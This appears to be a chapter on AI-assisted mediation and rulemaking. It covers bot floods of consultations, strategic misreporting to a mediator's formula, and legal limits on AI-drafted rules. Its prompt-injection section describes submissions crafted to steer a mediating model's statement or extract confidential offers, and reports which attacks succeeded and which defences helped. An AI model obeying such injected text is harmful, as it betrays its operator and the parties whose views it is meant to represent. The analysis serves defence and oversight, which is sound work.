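Even an unbiased model will write a misleading text if people give it misleading material. An outsider needs only the web address of a public consultation's form to flood the consultation with submissions. A party to the negotiation can misreport its priorities to the mediator. Anyone whose words reach the model unfiltered can attempt prompt injection, writing a submission designed to make the model follow the submitter's instructions instead of the operator's.

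### Flooding a consultation

In October 2023, the UK government asked the public about its plans to phase out tobacco sales and make vaping less attractive to children. The government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports 118,756 responses in eight weeks. Officials classed 90,835 of them, or 76.5 percent, as the work of bots and analysed the other 27,921.

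Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath examined the case in *Tobacco Control* in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), a news report on their study, all but two of the flagged responses answered only three questions, and more than 99.9 percent of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. If officials had counted every response, 81.3 percent of respondents would have seemed to oppose the restrictions. Among the valid responses, 79.6 percent supported them and 18 percent did not. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) calls this the first documented case of its kind in public health.

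Every flagged response to the smoking bill consultation consisted of ticked boxes with no written answers, which a short script can produce. The study doesn't identify the technology or the sender, so the evidence doesn't support headlines that blamed "AI bots", such as *Most responses to smoking bill consultation 'generated by AI bots'* (Bowthorpe, 2026). Maani and Gilmore think the pattern suggests a coordinated campaign and note that the tobacco industry has organised mass submissions before. But 64 percent of the respondents who openly declared links to that industry supported the restrictions.

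The attack was careless. The bots' data did not fit the route a person would have taken through the form, and many identical responses came in quick succession from a few internet addresses. These signs all relate to how the responses arrived, so a more careful attacker could avoid them. The form also had 27 boxes for written answers of up to 300 words, which a language model could fill differently every time. The bot responses in 2023 contained no text for a tool like Consult to sort, but large numbers of responses with varied text would produce themes that look like real concerns.

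An attacker might do more damage by posing as organisations than as individuals. The department used software to sort individuals' written answers but had people read those from organisations, which numbered only 896. Two hundred invented vape shops would have received closer attention than 90,000 invented individuals, and a convener looking for unrepresented groups might have mistaken them for such a group. Officials can easily detect this by looking up the names in a company register.

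In the best-documented American case, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in and around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 in June 2025 against rules to phase down gas heaters. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Did Fake Comments Sink SoCal Clean Heat Rules?*, the board had received more than 20,000 opposing comments. A Los Angeles Times investigation republished by GovTech traced the comments to CiviClick, a company that sells an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns. Agency staff then contacted a sample of the listed senders, and at least three said they had not written the comments, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* (2026). Local officials in North Carolina have made similar allegations about campaigns over gas infrastructure.

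The AI's role is less clear. Planning Magazine says only that a platform "may have helped generate" the emails. Three denials show that somebody used people's names without permission, but not how often this happened. Other senders may have knowingly put their names to text that a model wrote, which differs little from signing a template letter. The vote would have been tied if one board member had changed sides, but nobody has shown that the comments changed anyone's mind.

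Until recently, people could inflate a US federal comment count without submitting fake comments. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) explains that anyone attaching a file on the federal website could enter how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and that number was added to the public total. In a test, Marcum and Haddad raised one proposal's count from 310 to more than a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants that had received about 164,000. The government removed this option on 4 September 2026.

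An agency can defend itself against most of this manipulation by ignoring the number of comments. Marcum and Paine, former federal officials who handled public comments, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that the Administrative Procedure Act does not require agencies to consider volume. Ignoring it does little harm to honest participants, except those who hoped that numbers alone would persuade the agency.

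Ignoring the number of responses won't stop people from inventing arguments or organisations, so the agency also needs to check that the responses come from real people. It can email a random sample of senders and ask them to confirm. If 1 percent of the responses are forged, 300 replies give the agency a 95 percent chance of finding at least one forgery, provided that people whose names were misused reply as often as everyone else. The Irish government could not do this in its vaping consultation, which ran from November 2023 to January 2024 and drew 15,821 responses. It had collected no identifying information, so it accepted anyone who ticked "resident of Ireland", according to The Irish Times' *Vaping firm used financial incentives for consultation submissions, Government told* (2024).

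Software that detects AI-written text is a poor safeguard against manipulation. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) summarises research showing that paraphrasing or translation can defeat such detectors and that they can wrongly flag particular groups of writers. Detecting AI use also doesn't show manipulation, since a residents' group may use a model to write a sincere submission.

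Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos warned that every barrier to bots also makes it harder for real people to take part. A limit on responses per internet address could shut out residents who share a library's connection, and requiring names could deter workers who fear their employers. The UK health department withheld the technical data behind its classification, so nobody outside government can tell whether it also discarded genuine responses. A department that wants to keep its methods secret could still write to people whose responses it flagged and let them confirm their answers.

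### Misreporting priorities

Parties to a negotiation can manipulate the mediator without fake supporters, because it has to give weight to what they report about their own priorities. In the earlier example, the factory gives 70 of its 100 points to a late deadline and 30 to keeping its monitoring data private. The residents give 30 points to an early deadline and 70 to making the data public. If both sides report honestly, each wins the issue it cares about more and scores 70.

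Suppose the mediator's software gives each issue to the side that reports more points for it, then shifts part of an issue across until the reported totals are equal. The "adjusted winner" procedure, which Steven Brams and Alan Taylor devised in the 1990s, works this way. The factory now claims to value both issues at 50. It still gets the deadline, but its reported total is only 50 against the residents' 70, so the software gives it a share *x* of the monitoring issue:

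50 + 50*x* = 70 − 70*x*, so *x* = 1/6

For example, the factory might keep its readings for one of six pollutants private. Each side then has 58.3 points under the stated priorities. Under its true priorities, the factory has 70 + 30/6 = 75 points, while the residents have dropped to 58.3.

| Factory reports (deadline/data) | Residents report | Factory's true score | Residents' true score |
|---|---|---|---|
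| 70/30 (honest) | 30/70 (honest) | 70 | 70 |
| 50/50 | 30/70 (honest) | 75 | 58.3 |
| 31/69 | 30/70 (honest) | 78.4 | 50.4 |
| 20/80 | 30/70 (honest) | 20 | 53.3 |
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 50 | 50 |

The factory gains most from lying if it copies the residents' priorities almost exactly. If it reports 20 points for the deadline and 80 for the data, the software treats the data as the factory's main priority and gives the deadline to the residents, which leaves the factory with 20 points. To lie safely, a party therefore needs a good idea of what the other side wants. If both sides claim to value the issues equally, the software can't identify the trade at all. The last row shows the result, assuming the software then splits each issue evenly.

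A trade association is much better placed to manipulate the mediator than a citizen in an experiment. It has probably faced the same opponents over earlier rules, it can pay someone to study the mediator's formula, and a few points may be worth millions to its members. The citizens who tested the Habermas Machine had nothing to gain from a particular statement, so a regulator can infer very little from their apparent honesty about how companies or unions would behave.

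Theory offers limited help against manipulation. A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can ever get a better result by misreporting, whatever the others report. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) restates the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which covers voting rules that choose among three or more options without using chance. No such rule is strategy-proof if every option can win under some set of votes and no single voter always gets their way. The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses to pick statements, is not strategy-proof either. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a related result for bargaining in 1983. When a buyer and a seller each keep their price limit private, and a worthwhile deal may or may not exist, no voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy can both reward honesty and complete every worthwhile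 sale.

For simpler choices, some rules give parties no reason to misstate what they want. Suppose five parties want emissions cuts of 30, 35, 40, 60 and 70 percent. If the mediator takes the average, 47, the party that wants 70 can raise it to 53 by claiming to want 100. If the mediator takes the median, 40, that claim changes nothing. No party can gain by exaggerating as long as each prefers a result closer to its own figure. But the median works for only one number at a time, so the mediator can't use it to find a trade between a deadline and public data, and a party that dislikes the result can still go to court.

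Some voting rules are also harder to exploit in practice. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite a study that trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to vote strategically with limited information. The networks learned to exploit the Borda count, which awards points by rank, more easily than instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the weakest option round by round. A party that knows how the others ranked the drafts hardly needs AI, because five drafts can be ranked in only 120 ways and an ordinary program can try every ballot and pick the best. The mediator should therefore keep each party's ranking secret until every party has submitted one.

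The most likely sign of misreporting is a mismatch between the points a party assigns and its behaviour. The mediator should question a factory that has fought over deadlines in three previous rulemakings and now claims to care equally about the data. The mediator can also offer it an early deadline with private data. If the factory valued both issues at 50, it would find this as good as a late deadline with public data, but under its true priorities the offer is worth only 30 points. A well-prepared negotiator could bluff when answering a hypothetical question, but bluffing is riskier when the other side might accept the offer.

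A sturdier defence is to use reported points only to find packages, never to calculate how much each side deserves. If the mediator asks both sides to choose between the two possible trades, the factory gains nothing by hiding its preference for the late deadline. The resulting deal is coarser, because the mediator can no longer compensate a side that really did worse.

Asking for evidence, such as the factory's maintenance schedule, also helps, but it favours parties with records and lawyers. Residents can't document how much they care about the data. Honest parties also change their minds, as the buyer–seller experiment showed, so when a party changes its ranking, the mediator should ask why rather than accuse it of manipulation.

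### Prompt injection

A language model receives its operator's instructions and the parties' submissions as one stream of text, and it can treat one as the other. The most detailed test in a setting like mediation is in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), a doctoral thesis that reuses opinions from DeepMind's UK experiments. For 62 policy questions, the tests replaced one participant's opinion with an attack and had seven fairly small models write the group's statement. Software then classified each statement as for, against or ambiguous, and compared it with the one the same model had written without an attack.

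| Statement without the attack | Attack in favour: share that became "for" | Attack against: share that became "against" |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 79.2% | 49.2% |
| On the opposite side | 58% | 35.3% |

Groups without a clear majority were the most vulnerable to manipulation, because a single submission could change the outcome. Regulators are also most likely to want a mediator in disputes where no side has a clear majority.

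Submissions that were worded as orders to the model or insisted that no agreement was possible succeeded most often. Emotional appeals, fake expert endorsements and invented statistics were less effective. This suggests that the model's main weakness is confusing submissions with instructions, and that gullibility matters less. In a negotiation, falsely claiming deadlock may be the most tempting attack, since a company that does well under the existing rules gains if the talks collapse.

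These rates probably overstate the danger. Each attack replaced a genuine opinion, so in a group of five the balance of views could have shifted even if the model had ignored the attack. Larger current models may also resist attacks better. But the tests covered only attacks in ordinary language, and a determined attacker would try other kinds.

Gudiño-Rosero then added defences to one of the models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and measured how often the statement still departed from the expected stance.

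| Defence | Statements with the wrong stance |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| A detector deletes suspicious submissions | 47.7% |
| Detector, plus a second model reduces each opinion to a stance and bullet points | 41.6% |
| Both, plus training to count the stances before writing | 20.2% |

The detector caught 99.3 percent of the attacks and flagged none of the genuine opinions, but on its own it barely improved the results, so most of the remaining errors can't have come from missed attacks. The model was bad at identifying the majority opinion, and the largest gain came from teaching it to count. An untrained model given a calculator to do the counting reached 29.6 percent, while two training methods designed to make models ignore injected commands got no lower than 46 percent.

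This defence would need changes before a rulemaking committee could use it. It makes the model follow the majority, but a committee that needs unanimity has to consider every party's objection. Reducing opinions to bullet points can also remove conditions such as "only if a worker sits on the safety committee", and the second model may add reasons that nobody gave. Even without any attack, the full defence changed the stance of about 15 percent of statements, so honest groups would face this distortion every time they used it.

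The detector's perfect record on genuine opinions may not hold for regulatory submissions either, because they are full of commands, such as demands that the agency withdraw a proposal or ignore a company's cost figures. Attackers can also study any published detector and learn to evade it. A person should therefore review each flagged submission and can ask its author to explain or rewrite it. If flagged submissions were deleted automatically, a party could be excluded because of a software error.

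The mediator's staff can read everything that goes into the model, since there are at most 25 parties. They should read the text exactly as the software extracts it, because some academics have put hidden instructions in their papers to influence AI reviewers. The mediator can also check for manipulation by removing one submission and running the model again to see whether the draft changes direction. An honest submission can have the same effect in an evenly split group, so the mediator still has to read it before drawing a conclusion. For large consultations, Gudiño-Rosero suggests drafting statements in small groups and merging them in stages, which confines an attack to one group's text at first.

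A mediator's model also has access to confidential information. The thesis lists extracting information among the attacks ordinary users can make, but its experiments tested only attempts to change a statement. In caucus mediation, a campaigner might write a submission intended to make the model reveal the lowest offer a factory would accept. Instructing the model to keep that figure confidential is weak protection, because prompt injection works by overriding instructions. Keeping the parties' files apart, as Bergen and Kraus's interview system does, is safer, although the model will then miss some possible trades between the parties.

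## Turning an agreement into a rule the law will uphold

Parties who settle a dispute usually leave with a list of agreed terms, which the agency must then turn into two documents. The rule text sets out what people must do. The preamble, published with it, explains the legal authority, the evidence and the reasons, and in the final version responds to public comments. A language model can draft both in minutes, but the inspectors and judges who later apply the rule weren't at the talks, so they will rely on the written text.

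### When a vague clause reaches an inspector

Suppose the factory and the residents have agreed on "15 days for leaks, unless it's unsafe". A model turns this into a clause:

> An operator must repair a leak within 15 days of its detection. If the repair would be unsafe while the plant is running, the operator may postpone it until the next shutdown.

Both sides can sign this wording because each interprets it differently. The factory assumes that its own engineers decide what is unsafe and that "shutdown" means the planned one in three years' time. The residents assume that someone independent decides and that "shutdown" means any stoppage long enough to do the work. The two interpretations conflict once a leak appears.

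| What happens | Factory's reading | Residents' reading |
|---|---|---|
| The factory's engineer calls the repair unsafe and an outside engineer disagrees | The repair may wait | Violation after 15 days |
| A power cut stops the plant for two days, and it restarts with the leak unrepaired | The repair may wait for the planned shutdown | Violation |
| A neighbour's monitor detects the leak a month before the factory's does | The 15 days start with the factory's reading | The 15 days start with the neighbour's |

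An inspector has to choose one reading, and the factory can challenge that choice in court. Enforcement policy may also favour the factory. The US Department of Transportation's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026), for example, bars enforcement lawyers from relying on unduly expansive readings of a rule or using informal guidance to add duties to it. An agency with similar procedures would struggle to penalise the factory in any of these cases, so the residents may have conceded more than they realised.

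The drafter could close the gaps by requiring an independent engineer to certify the danger, counting any stoppage longer than 24 hours as a shutdown, and starting the 15 days when anyone reports a reading to the operator. A model can help find such gaps by inventing awkward cases. Each party marks every case as a violation or not, without seeing the other's marks, and a mismatch shows that they haven't really agreed. The parties should then settle the point themselves, because a model asked only to make the clause clearer may pick one reading and so change the deal.

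Parties sometimes leave a gap on purpose because they could lose the whole agreement by fighting over a rare event. This can be sensible as long as both sides know about the gap.

### Why the bargain is not a reason

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) directs courts to set aside rules that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *State Farm*, a 1983 case about car safety restraints, the Supreme Court said that a rule typically fails this test if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. The rule has to pass this test even if every party has signed the agreement.

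This makes it harder to defend the trades that make agreement possible. The factory got its late deadline because the residents cared more about the monitoring data. If Congress told the agency to set deadlines according to health and cost, the agency needs evidence that the date makes sense apart from the trade, such as the danger of fitting equipment while the plant is running.

The best evidence for a rule may be in the mediator's private file. Under its procedures, the Transportation Department must describe in the public record any material information from outsiders that it relies on for a rule. An agency with the same requirement could base the deadline on the factory's maintenance schedule only if the factory let it publish the substance of that schedule.

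A model asked to justify the deadline will produce a plausible reason, whether or not that was the real reason. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, warn that an agency that rubber-stamps a model's choice risks having a court find its reasons "contrived". The Supreme Court used that word in 2019, when it rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census. Officials can reduce the risk by writing down their reasons first and having the model draft from them.

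### What US agencies have tried

The most ambitious plan for model-drafted rules came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk led. In a presentation that leaked in July 2025, DOGE proposed using AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations by January 2026 and claimed this would save 93 percent of the working hours. According to Ascher and Lewis, the plan allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-generated proposal and 0.01 seconds per comment, or about 17 minutes for 100,000 comments.

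When Ascher and Lewis wrote, the expected flood of proposals had not reached the White House for review. Public Citizen, a campaign group that opposes AI in rulemaking, describes a planned tool called SweetREX that would pick rules to eliminate, draft the proposals, analyse the comments and draft the final rules. Each agency would decide how much human oversight to add. It is unclear whether any agency has used it.

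ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Transportation Department had shown more than 100 employees how Google's Gemini could draft rules. One employee recalled the presenter claiming that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work. "We want good enough," said Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, according to meeting notes. He told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that a rule should go from idea to White House review in 30 days.

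In the demonstration, Gemini produced a document that resembled a notice of proposed rulemaking. But one employee recalled that it lacked the text that goes into the Code of Federal Regulations, which is the part that people have to obey and that negotiating parties bargain over. Today's models are more capable, so they are less likely to omit something so obvious.

Staff objected that writing rules takes knowledge of the subject, the statutes and the case law, and that mistakes could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. Mike Horton, formerly the Department of Transportation's acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules. The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, which left fewer people to catch errors. Its *DOT AI Strategy Part III Compliance Plan* (2025) had acknowledged that the department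 lacked some of the technical capabilities it needed to use AI at scale.

Under the department's April 2026 procedures, which don't mention AI, faster drafting would probably save less time than Zerzan hoped. Reviewing offices have 7 days to comment on a draft and the drafters have 14 days to respond, which could use 21 of the 30 days. A task force that meets about once a month normally has to approve the project first. After publication, the public generally gets at least 30 days to comment, or 60 for a significant rule. The procedures define a facilitator in negotiated rulemaking as "a person" who impartially aids the talks, so a model could assist a facilitator but probably couldn't replace one.

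An employee told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft a rule for the Federal Aviation Administration. It is unclear whether the government has since issued that rule or any other drafted with AI. Most known uses of AI involve handling comments. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reported in August that the department was using AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. Former officials told Lee that courts might overturn actions that relied on such tools.

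### Skewed summaries and closed minds

Senior officials must consider the public's comments, but they don't have to read every one themselves. Cary Coglianese, quoted in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026), recalls that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces by topic.

In *National Small Shipments Traffic Conference v. ICC*, a 1984 case against the Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal appeals court warned that officials who depend on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach their duty to consider comments. Ascher and Lewis think a machine summary could violate the same rule, although they concede that the rule's limits are far from clear.

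The court's reasoning should apply whether a person or a model wrote the summary, because the duty to consider comments belongs to the official who reads it. A challenger would have to show that the official relied on the summary and that it was severely skewed. The small average gaps researchers have found in how models represent minority views probably wouldn't be severe enough, but omitting the instrument maker's warning that no monitor can measure the proposed limit might be.

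Proving that an official relied on the summary would be hard, because agencies usually keep internal drafts out of the record that a court sees. Challengers will often do better by comparing the comments with the preamble. If the agency never answers the instrument maker there, it has failed to address a significant comment, regardless of how the point was lost. The 1984 warning would matter more if the agency answered a distorted version of the comment, for instance by treating "no monitor can measure this" as a complaint about cost.

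Officials must also keep a somewhat open mind. A court can disqualify an official who has an "unalterably closed mind", but Ascher and Lewis know of no challenger who has met that standard. They suggest AI might change this, because a model's instructions can make it incapable of accepting criticism.

An agency is most tempted to tell a model to defend a proposed rule against every comment when the rule came out of a negotiation and the agency wants to keep the deal together. But that instruction is written evidence that the agency had stopped considering comments. The agency should instead ask the model which comments give good reasons to change the text, and take those back to the parties.

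### What the agency must disclose

Courts have long required agencies that rely on a computer model, such as one that forecasts pollution, to explain the model's assumptions and methods. Ascher and Lewis argue that an agency using a language model must likewise explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the output, and why it considers the results reliable. Their analogy is strongest when the output serves as evidence, such as a count of how many commenters reported a problem, and weaker when an official uses a model to tidy up a paragraph.

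The Transportation Department's procedures require a proposal to identify the material "models" behind it. The term appears in a list with data and studies, so the drafters probably meant analytical models, and it is unclear whether the term covers a language model such as Gemini.

In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher accepts that the APA might not require agencies to disclose every use of AI. He suggests that members of the public ask about it in their comments, since the agency will probably have to give a reasoned reply to any legal arguments they make. In one such comment, his organisation, Governing for Impact, asked the Office of Personnel Management to disclose its prompts, the model's outputs, the checks staff had made, and the role of any outsiders. Agencies must also publish inventories of their AI uses, but these don't show how a tool affected a particular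 rule.

Disclosing the prompts behind a mediated rule could expose the parties' private limits, so the agency should draft the rule on a separate system that never receives the mediator's files. It could then publish the drafting prompts without revealing those limits.

### How much of the work people must do

Ascher and Lewis read the APA as requiring people to do a substantial part of the thinking. They argue that an agency that approves a model's choice after a cursory look has not deliberated, even if the explanation reads well. They cite an appeals court's principle that responsibility for policy must stay "with the agency rather than the computer". At the panel Government Executive covered, Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute said judges may also struggle to review a decision when nobody can trace how the model reached it. The courts have little guidance on this because, as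 The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026) points out, legal scholars have assumed that the decision-makers under review are human.

One argument for freer use is that senior officials have always signed text that junior staff or contractors wrote. Courts judge the reasons an agency publishes and rarely ask who drafted them. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), the Supreme Court also told judges not to add procedures to those Congress had required, which makes it harder for courts to impose special ones for AI. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking*, an early essay, suggested that experts could outline replies to comments and have a model write them up, and that models are most useful when people who know the subject can verify the output. DOGE's former general counsel, whom Ascher and Lewis quote, expects agencies to use every available AI tool but still to need lawyers and policy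 experts for substantial work afterwards.

Both sides therefore accept human review but disagree about how much of it the law requires. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) proposes treating a model as a junior employee and not using it where checking the work takes as much effort as doing it. For example, a lawyer can check a claim that a rule fits one court decision much more easily than a claim that it fits all of them.

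Summaries of thousands of comments may fail this test, though Ascher suggests that agencies could try a model on past rulemakings and compare its summaries with their own. But in *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for Public Citizen, Skerry expects that checking an AI-built record would take longer than having experts build it.

DOGE's 12 minutes would fail any reasonable standard. A person reading 250 words a minute would read 3,000 words in that time, but the Transportation Department's April procedures fill 24 pages of three-column print.

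The parties to a negotiated rule have a strong reason to check its text against the deal they made. The preamble is riskier because it contains the responses to people who weren't part of the negotiation, and the parties have little reason to check whether those responses are fair. The agency's staff should spend most of their review time on the preamble.

The closest court ruling is about grants rather than rules. DOGE staff had asked ChatGPT whether humanities grants were related to diversity, equity and inclusion, and told it to answer in fewer than 120 characters. In May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that terminating more than 1,400 grants was unlawful. According to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026), she found that the terminations lacked statutory authority and violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and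 equal protection. These grounds don't make it unlawful to use a model.

McMahon's criticisms of how DOGE used ChatGPT would still worry an agency that drafts rules with a model. The Miami Herald reported that she found the prompts ill-defined and lacking in context. The Authors Guild, one of the plaintiffs, quotes her suspicion that ChatGPT had supplied "rationales" simply to give users what they seemed to want. An official who asks a model to defend a deadline the parties have already agreed on invites the same suspicion.

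Congress may encourage some uses of AI. Skerry describes a pending bill, H.R. 67, that would add AI to the tools agencies can use to assess mass comments.

### The UK and the European Union

UK courts judge consultations by the Gunning principles, which come from a 1985 case about school closures and which the Supreme Court endorsed in 2014. The government must consult while its proposals are at a formative stage, give people enough information and time to respond, and conscientiously take their responses into account. A regulator that signs a deal with the main parties before consulting everyone else could therefore breach the first requirement, whether or not it uses a model to read the responses.

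Ministers may rely on officials' summaries of consultation responses. Conscientious consideration doesn't require a minister to read every response, or the government to answer each significant point as a US agency must. But the minister has to know the facts that matter to the decision. In a 2005 case about a ban on the herbal remedy kava-kava, the Court of Appeal held that what officials know doesn't count as the minister's knowledge if they leave it out of the briefing. A court would probably apply the same rule to a machine summary, so a table of common themes would not be enough if it left out an objection that could defeat the policy.

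EU institutions must state the reasons for their legal acts but have no general duty to answer every significant comment. The EU's AI Act lists some tools for alternative dispute resolution that help apply the law to particular facts as high-risk, but it does not list drafting regulations. The high-risk category could therefore cover a model that mediates a dispute over a leak at one factory, but probably not one that helps negotiate a future rule on leaks. The Act also requires organisations to disclose that AI generated a text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

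### Who answers for an error

Suppose the parties agree that any stoppage longer than 24 hours counts as a shutdown, but the threshold in the model's last draft is 72 hours. Nobody notices, everyone signs, and the agency issues the rule. The agency is responsible for the mistake. Tech Policy Press' *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI* reports that the judge in the humanities case treated ChatGPT's classifications as "the Government's own" because officials had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the results. The same reasoning should apply to a rule. The parties' signatures don't change this, because people outside the talks can still sue the agency over what it published.

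Until the agency corrects the text, the factory can follow the 72-hour version, which leaves the residents worse off. The Transportation Department's procedures allow it to correct minor clerical errors without a new comment round. But changing 72 hours to 24 alters what plants have to do, so an agency would probably need to consult the public again.

The error could also undo the deal. If the parties' promises not to sue depend on the final rule matching the agreed text, as in the wood-stove negotiation, any party with second thoughts could use the discrepancy to back out of the deal.

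A court can also undo a trade by striking down one clause and leaving the rest. If it removes the factory's late deadline but keeps the duty to publish data, the factory loses what it got in return for publishing. The parties should therefore state in the agreement which clauses depend on each other, and the agency should explain why in the preamble, although a court might not follow that explanation.

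The agency's contract with the model's vendor determines whether the agency can recover any money from the vendor. The agency should name one official to compare the final text with the agreed terms, line by line, before anyone signs.

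## Auditing the model's text before it shapes a rule

A line-by-line comparison with the agreed terms will catch a 72 where the parties settled on 24, but not an objection that the model dropped from a summary weeks earlier. Officials and parties may rely on a dozen pieces of mediated text before anyone signs, so each one that could affect the rule needs an audit before people act on it.

An auditor would take these steps in order:

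1. Fix the tests and pass marks before the model writes anything.
2. Record the model's version, instructions and inputs.
3. Trace each claim in the text to the submissions behind it.
4. Check what the text leaves out.
5. Test whether the text tilts towards a party.
6. Let each party correct the account of its own views.
7. Publish the results with the text.

Researchers have tested several of these steps separately, mostly outside rulemaking. Nobody has tested the whole sequence on a negotiated rule.

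### Setting the pass marks

An auditor who reads the text before choosing a standard can usually find one that it meets. An agency can also keep redrafting the text until a version passes by chance. Suppose a summary misstates 2 percent of submissions, and it passes if a random check of 100 finds no errors. It has a 13 percent chance of passing. If the agency redrafts it four times and every version has the same error rate, the chance that at least one of the five passes is about 51 percent. The audit plan should therefore limit the number of attempts and require the agency to report the failures.

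The pass marks also have to be stricter for serious errors than for trivial ones. A plan might tolerate one minor error in 60 submissions from each group, but fail any summary that drops an objection which, if true, would make the rule unworkable. People and models need written criteria to make that distinction consistently. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studied how well models check AI-written notes of medical consultations. When two models graded the importance of the same details without written criteria, their agreement was 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With written criteria, a different pair of models reached 0.66 on a different set of details.

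A point could count as critical if it concerns whether the rule is lawful, safe or enforceable. The parties should agree on the criteria for critical points at the start, before anyone knows whose points the model will leave out.

### Recording what the model did

The record should let someone else repeat the work. *AI as a Research Assistant for Regulatory Studies* (Thevenard, 2026) describes using a model to classify 5,814 comments sent to Brazil's telecommunications regulator. Thevenard advises researchers to keep the model's version, settings, instructions and logs, because companies replace their models and the same instructions can later give different results. In a negotiation, the record should also include discarded drafts and every change a person made.

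Much of this record is confidential because it may contain the parties' limits. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes a way to check such a record without publishing it. The system computes a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. It stores one hash for the original submission and another for the cleaned-up text that the model reads, along with codes for the model and its instructions. A protected part of the processor then signs these codes together with the output.

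A mediator could publish the hashes and keep the files private. If a party later suspects that someone edited its submission, an auditor can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. The mediator should add a random string to each file before hashing it. Otherwise, an opponent could guess a short text such as "our limit is 38 percent", hash it and look for a match.

The signature shows which model and instructions produced the text, but not whether the text is good, because a model with slanted instructions would also produce a valid signature.

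### Tracing each claim

The auditor next looks for the passages that support each claim in the text. The claim "Most small refiners oppose the deadline" needs links to enough of the refiners' submissions to justify "most". Software can confirm that a quotation appears in a submission, but a person should judge whether it supports the claim.

*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a study of software developers' survey answers, shows how such an audit can work. Three models read all the answers independently and proposed themes, each with the participants' ID numbers and exact words. Two researchers then checked whether each label captured what the developers had described and whether the cited answers supported it. They approved the list of labels before the models applied it to all the answers.

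Some methods make tracing impossible. Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle compared four methods at Cambridge, including the scripted analysis of 63 United Nations documents that Leam describes. A code here is a short label for a passage.

| Method | Result | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Five experts reading by hand | Deepest analysis, including unstated assumptions | Labelled passages |
| GPT-4 in a chat window with a written protocol | 713 codes, which people built into 12 themes | A quotation for every code |
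| Script that sent each document to a GPT model | 473 codes and 57 themes, which people cut to nine | A quotation for every code |
| Statistical topic model | 14 rough topics | No quotations |

All four methods covered the same core subjects, such as human rights and security, so an official who saw only the main headings could not have told a careful analysis from a crude one. The topic model would fail this step of the audit. Turobov and Coyle preferred the chat workflow because it balanced depth and coverage, although it sometimes produced spurious output and people had to check it throughout. They treat the written protocol as a governance document and want a senior official in each department to approve the method.

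The experts also noticed context that the models missed. Quotations can't reveal such omissions, even if the most important claim is missing, because they support only the claims that the text includes.

### Why a random check can miss a small group

Suppose a consultation draws 10,000 submissions, 200 of them from small refiners. The model misses the point of half the refiners' submissions and handles all the others correctly.

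| Check | Refiners' submissions in the check | Errors expected | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 submissions at random | 6 | 3 | 1% |
| 60 submissions from the small refiners | 60 | 30 | 50% |

The 1 percent error rate is accurate for the consultation as a whole and looks acceptable, but the agency needs to know about the 50 percent error rate for small refiners, because they are the ones who might sue. The random check also has about a 5 percent chance of finding no errors.

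If an auditor checks 300 results and finds no errors, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence only that the true error rate is below about 1 percent. At a true rate of 1 percent, the chance of 300 correct results in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 percent, and at higher rates it would be smaller. A set of 10,000 submissions could therefore still contain about 100 errors, all of them in submissions from the small refiners.

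Dividing three by the number of checks gives a quick approximation of the upper limit. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a study of the time AI saves, calculates the limit exactly for 140 error-free briefs and gets 2.1 percent. Sixty clean checks within one group give a limit of about 5 percent.

Published studies often rely on a single random check. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), a researcher compared a model's themes with a person's for 200 random survey responses and found agreement on 95.9 percent of labelling decisions. Such a check is reasonable for learning what students generally liked, but 200 random submissions from the consultation above would include only about four from the small refiners. Agreement per decision can also overstate a tool's accuracy. If there are seven possible themes and the average response mentions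 one, software that assigned no themes would be right on 86 percent of decisions.

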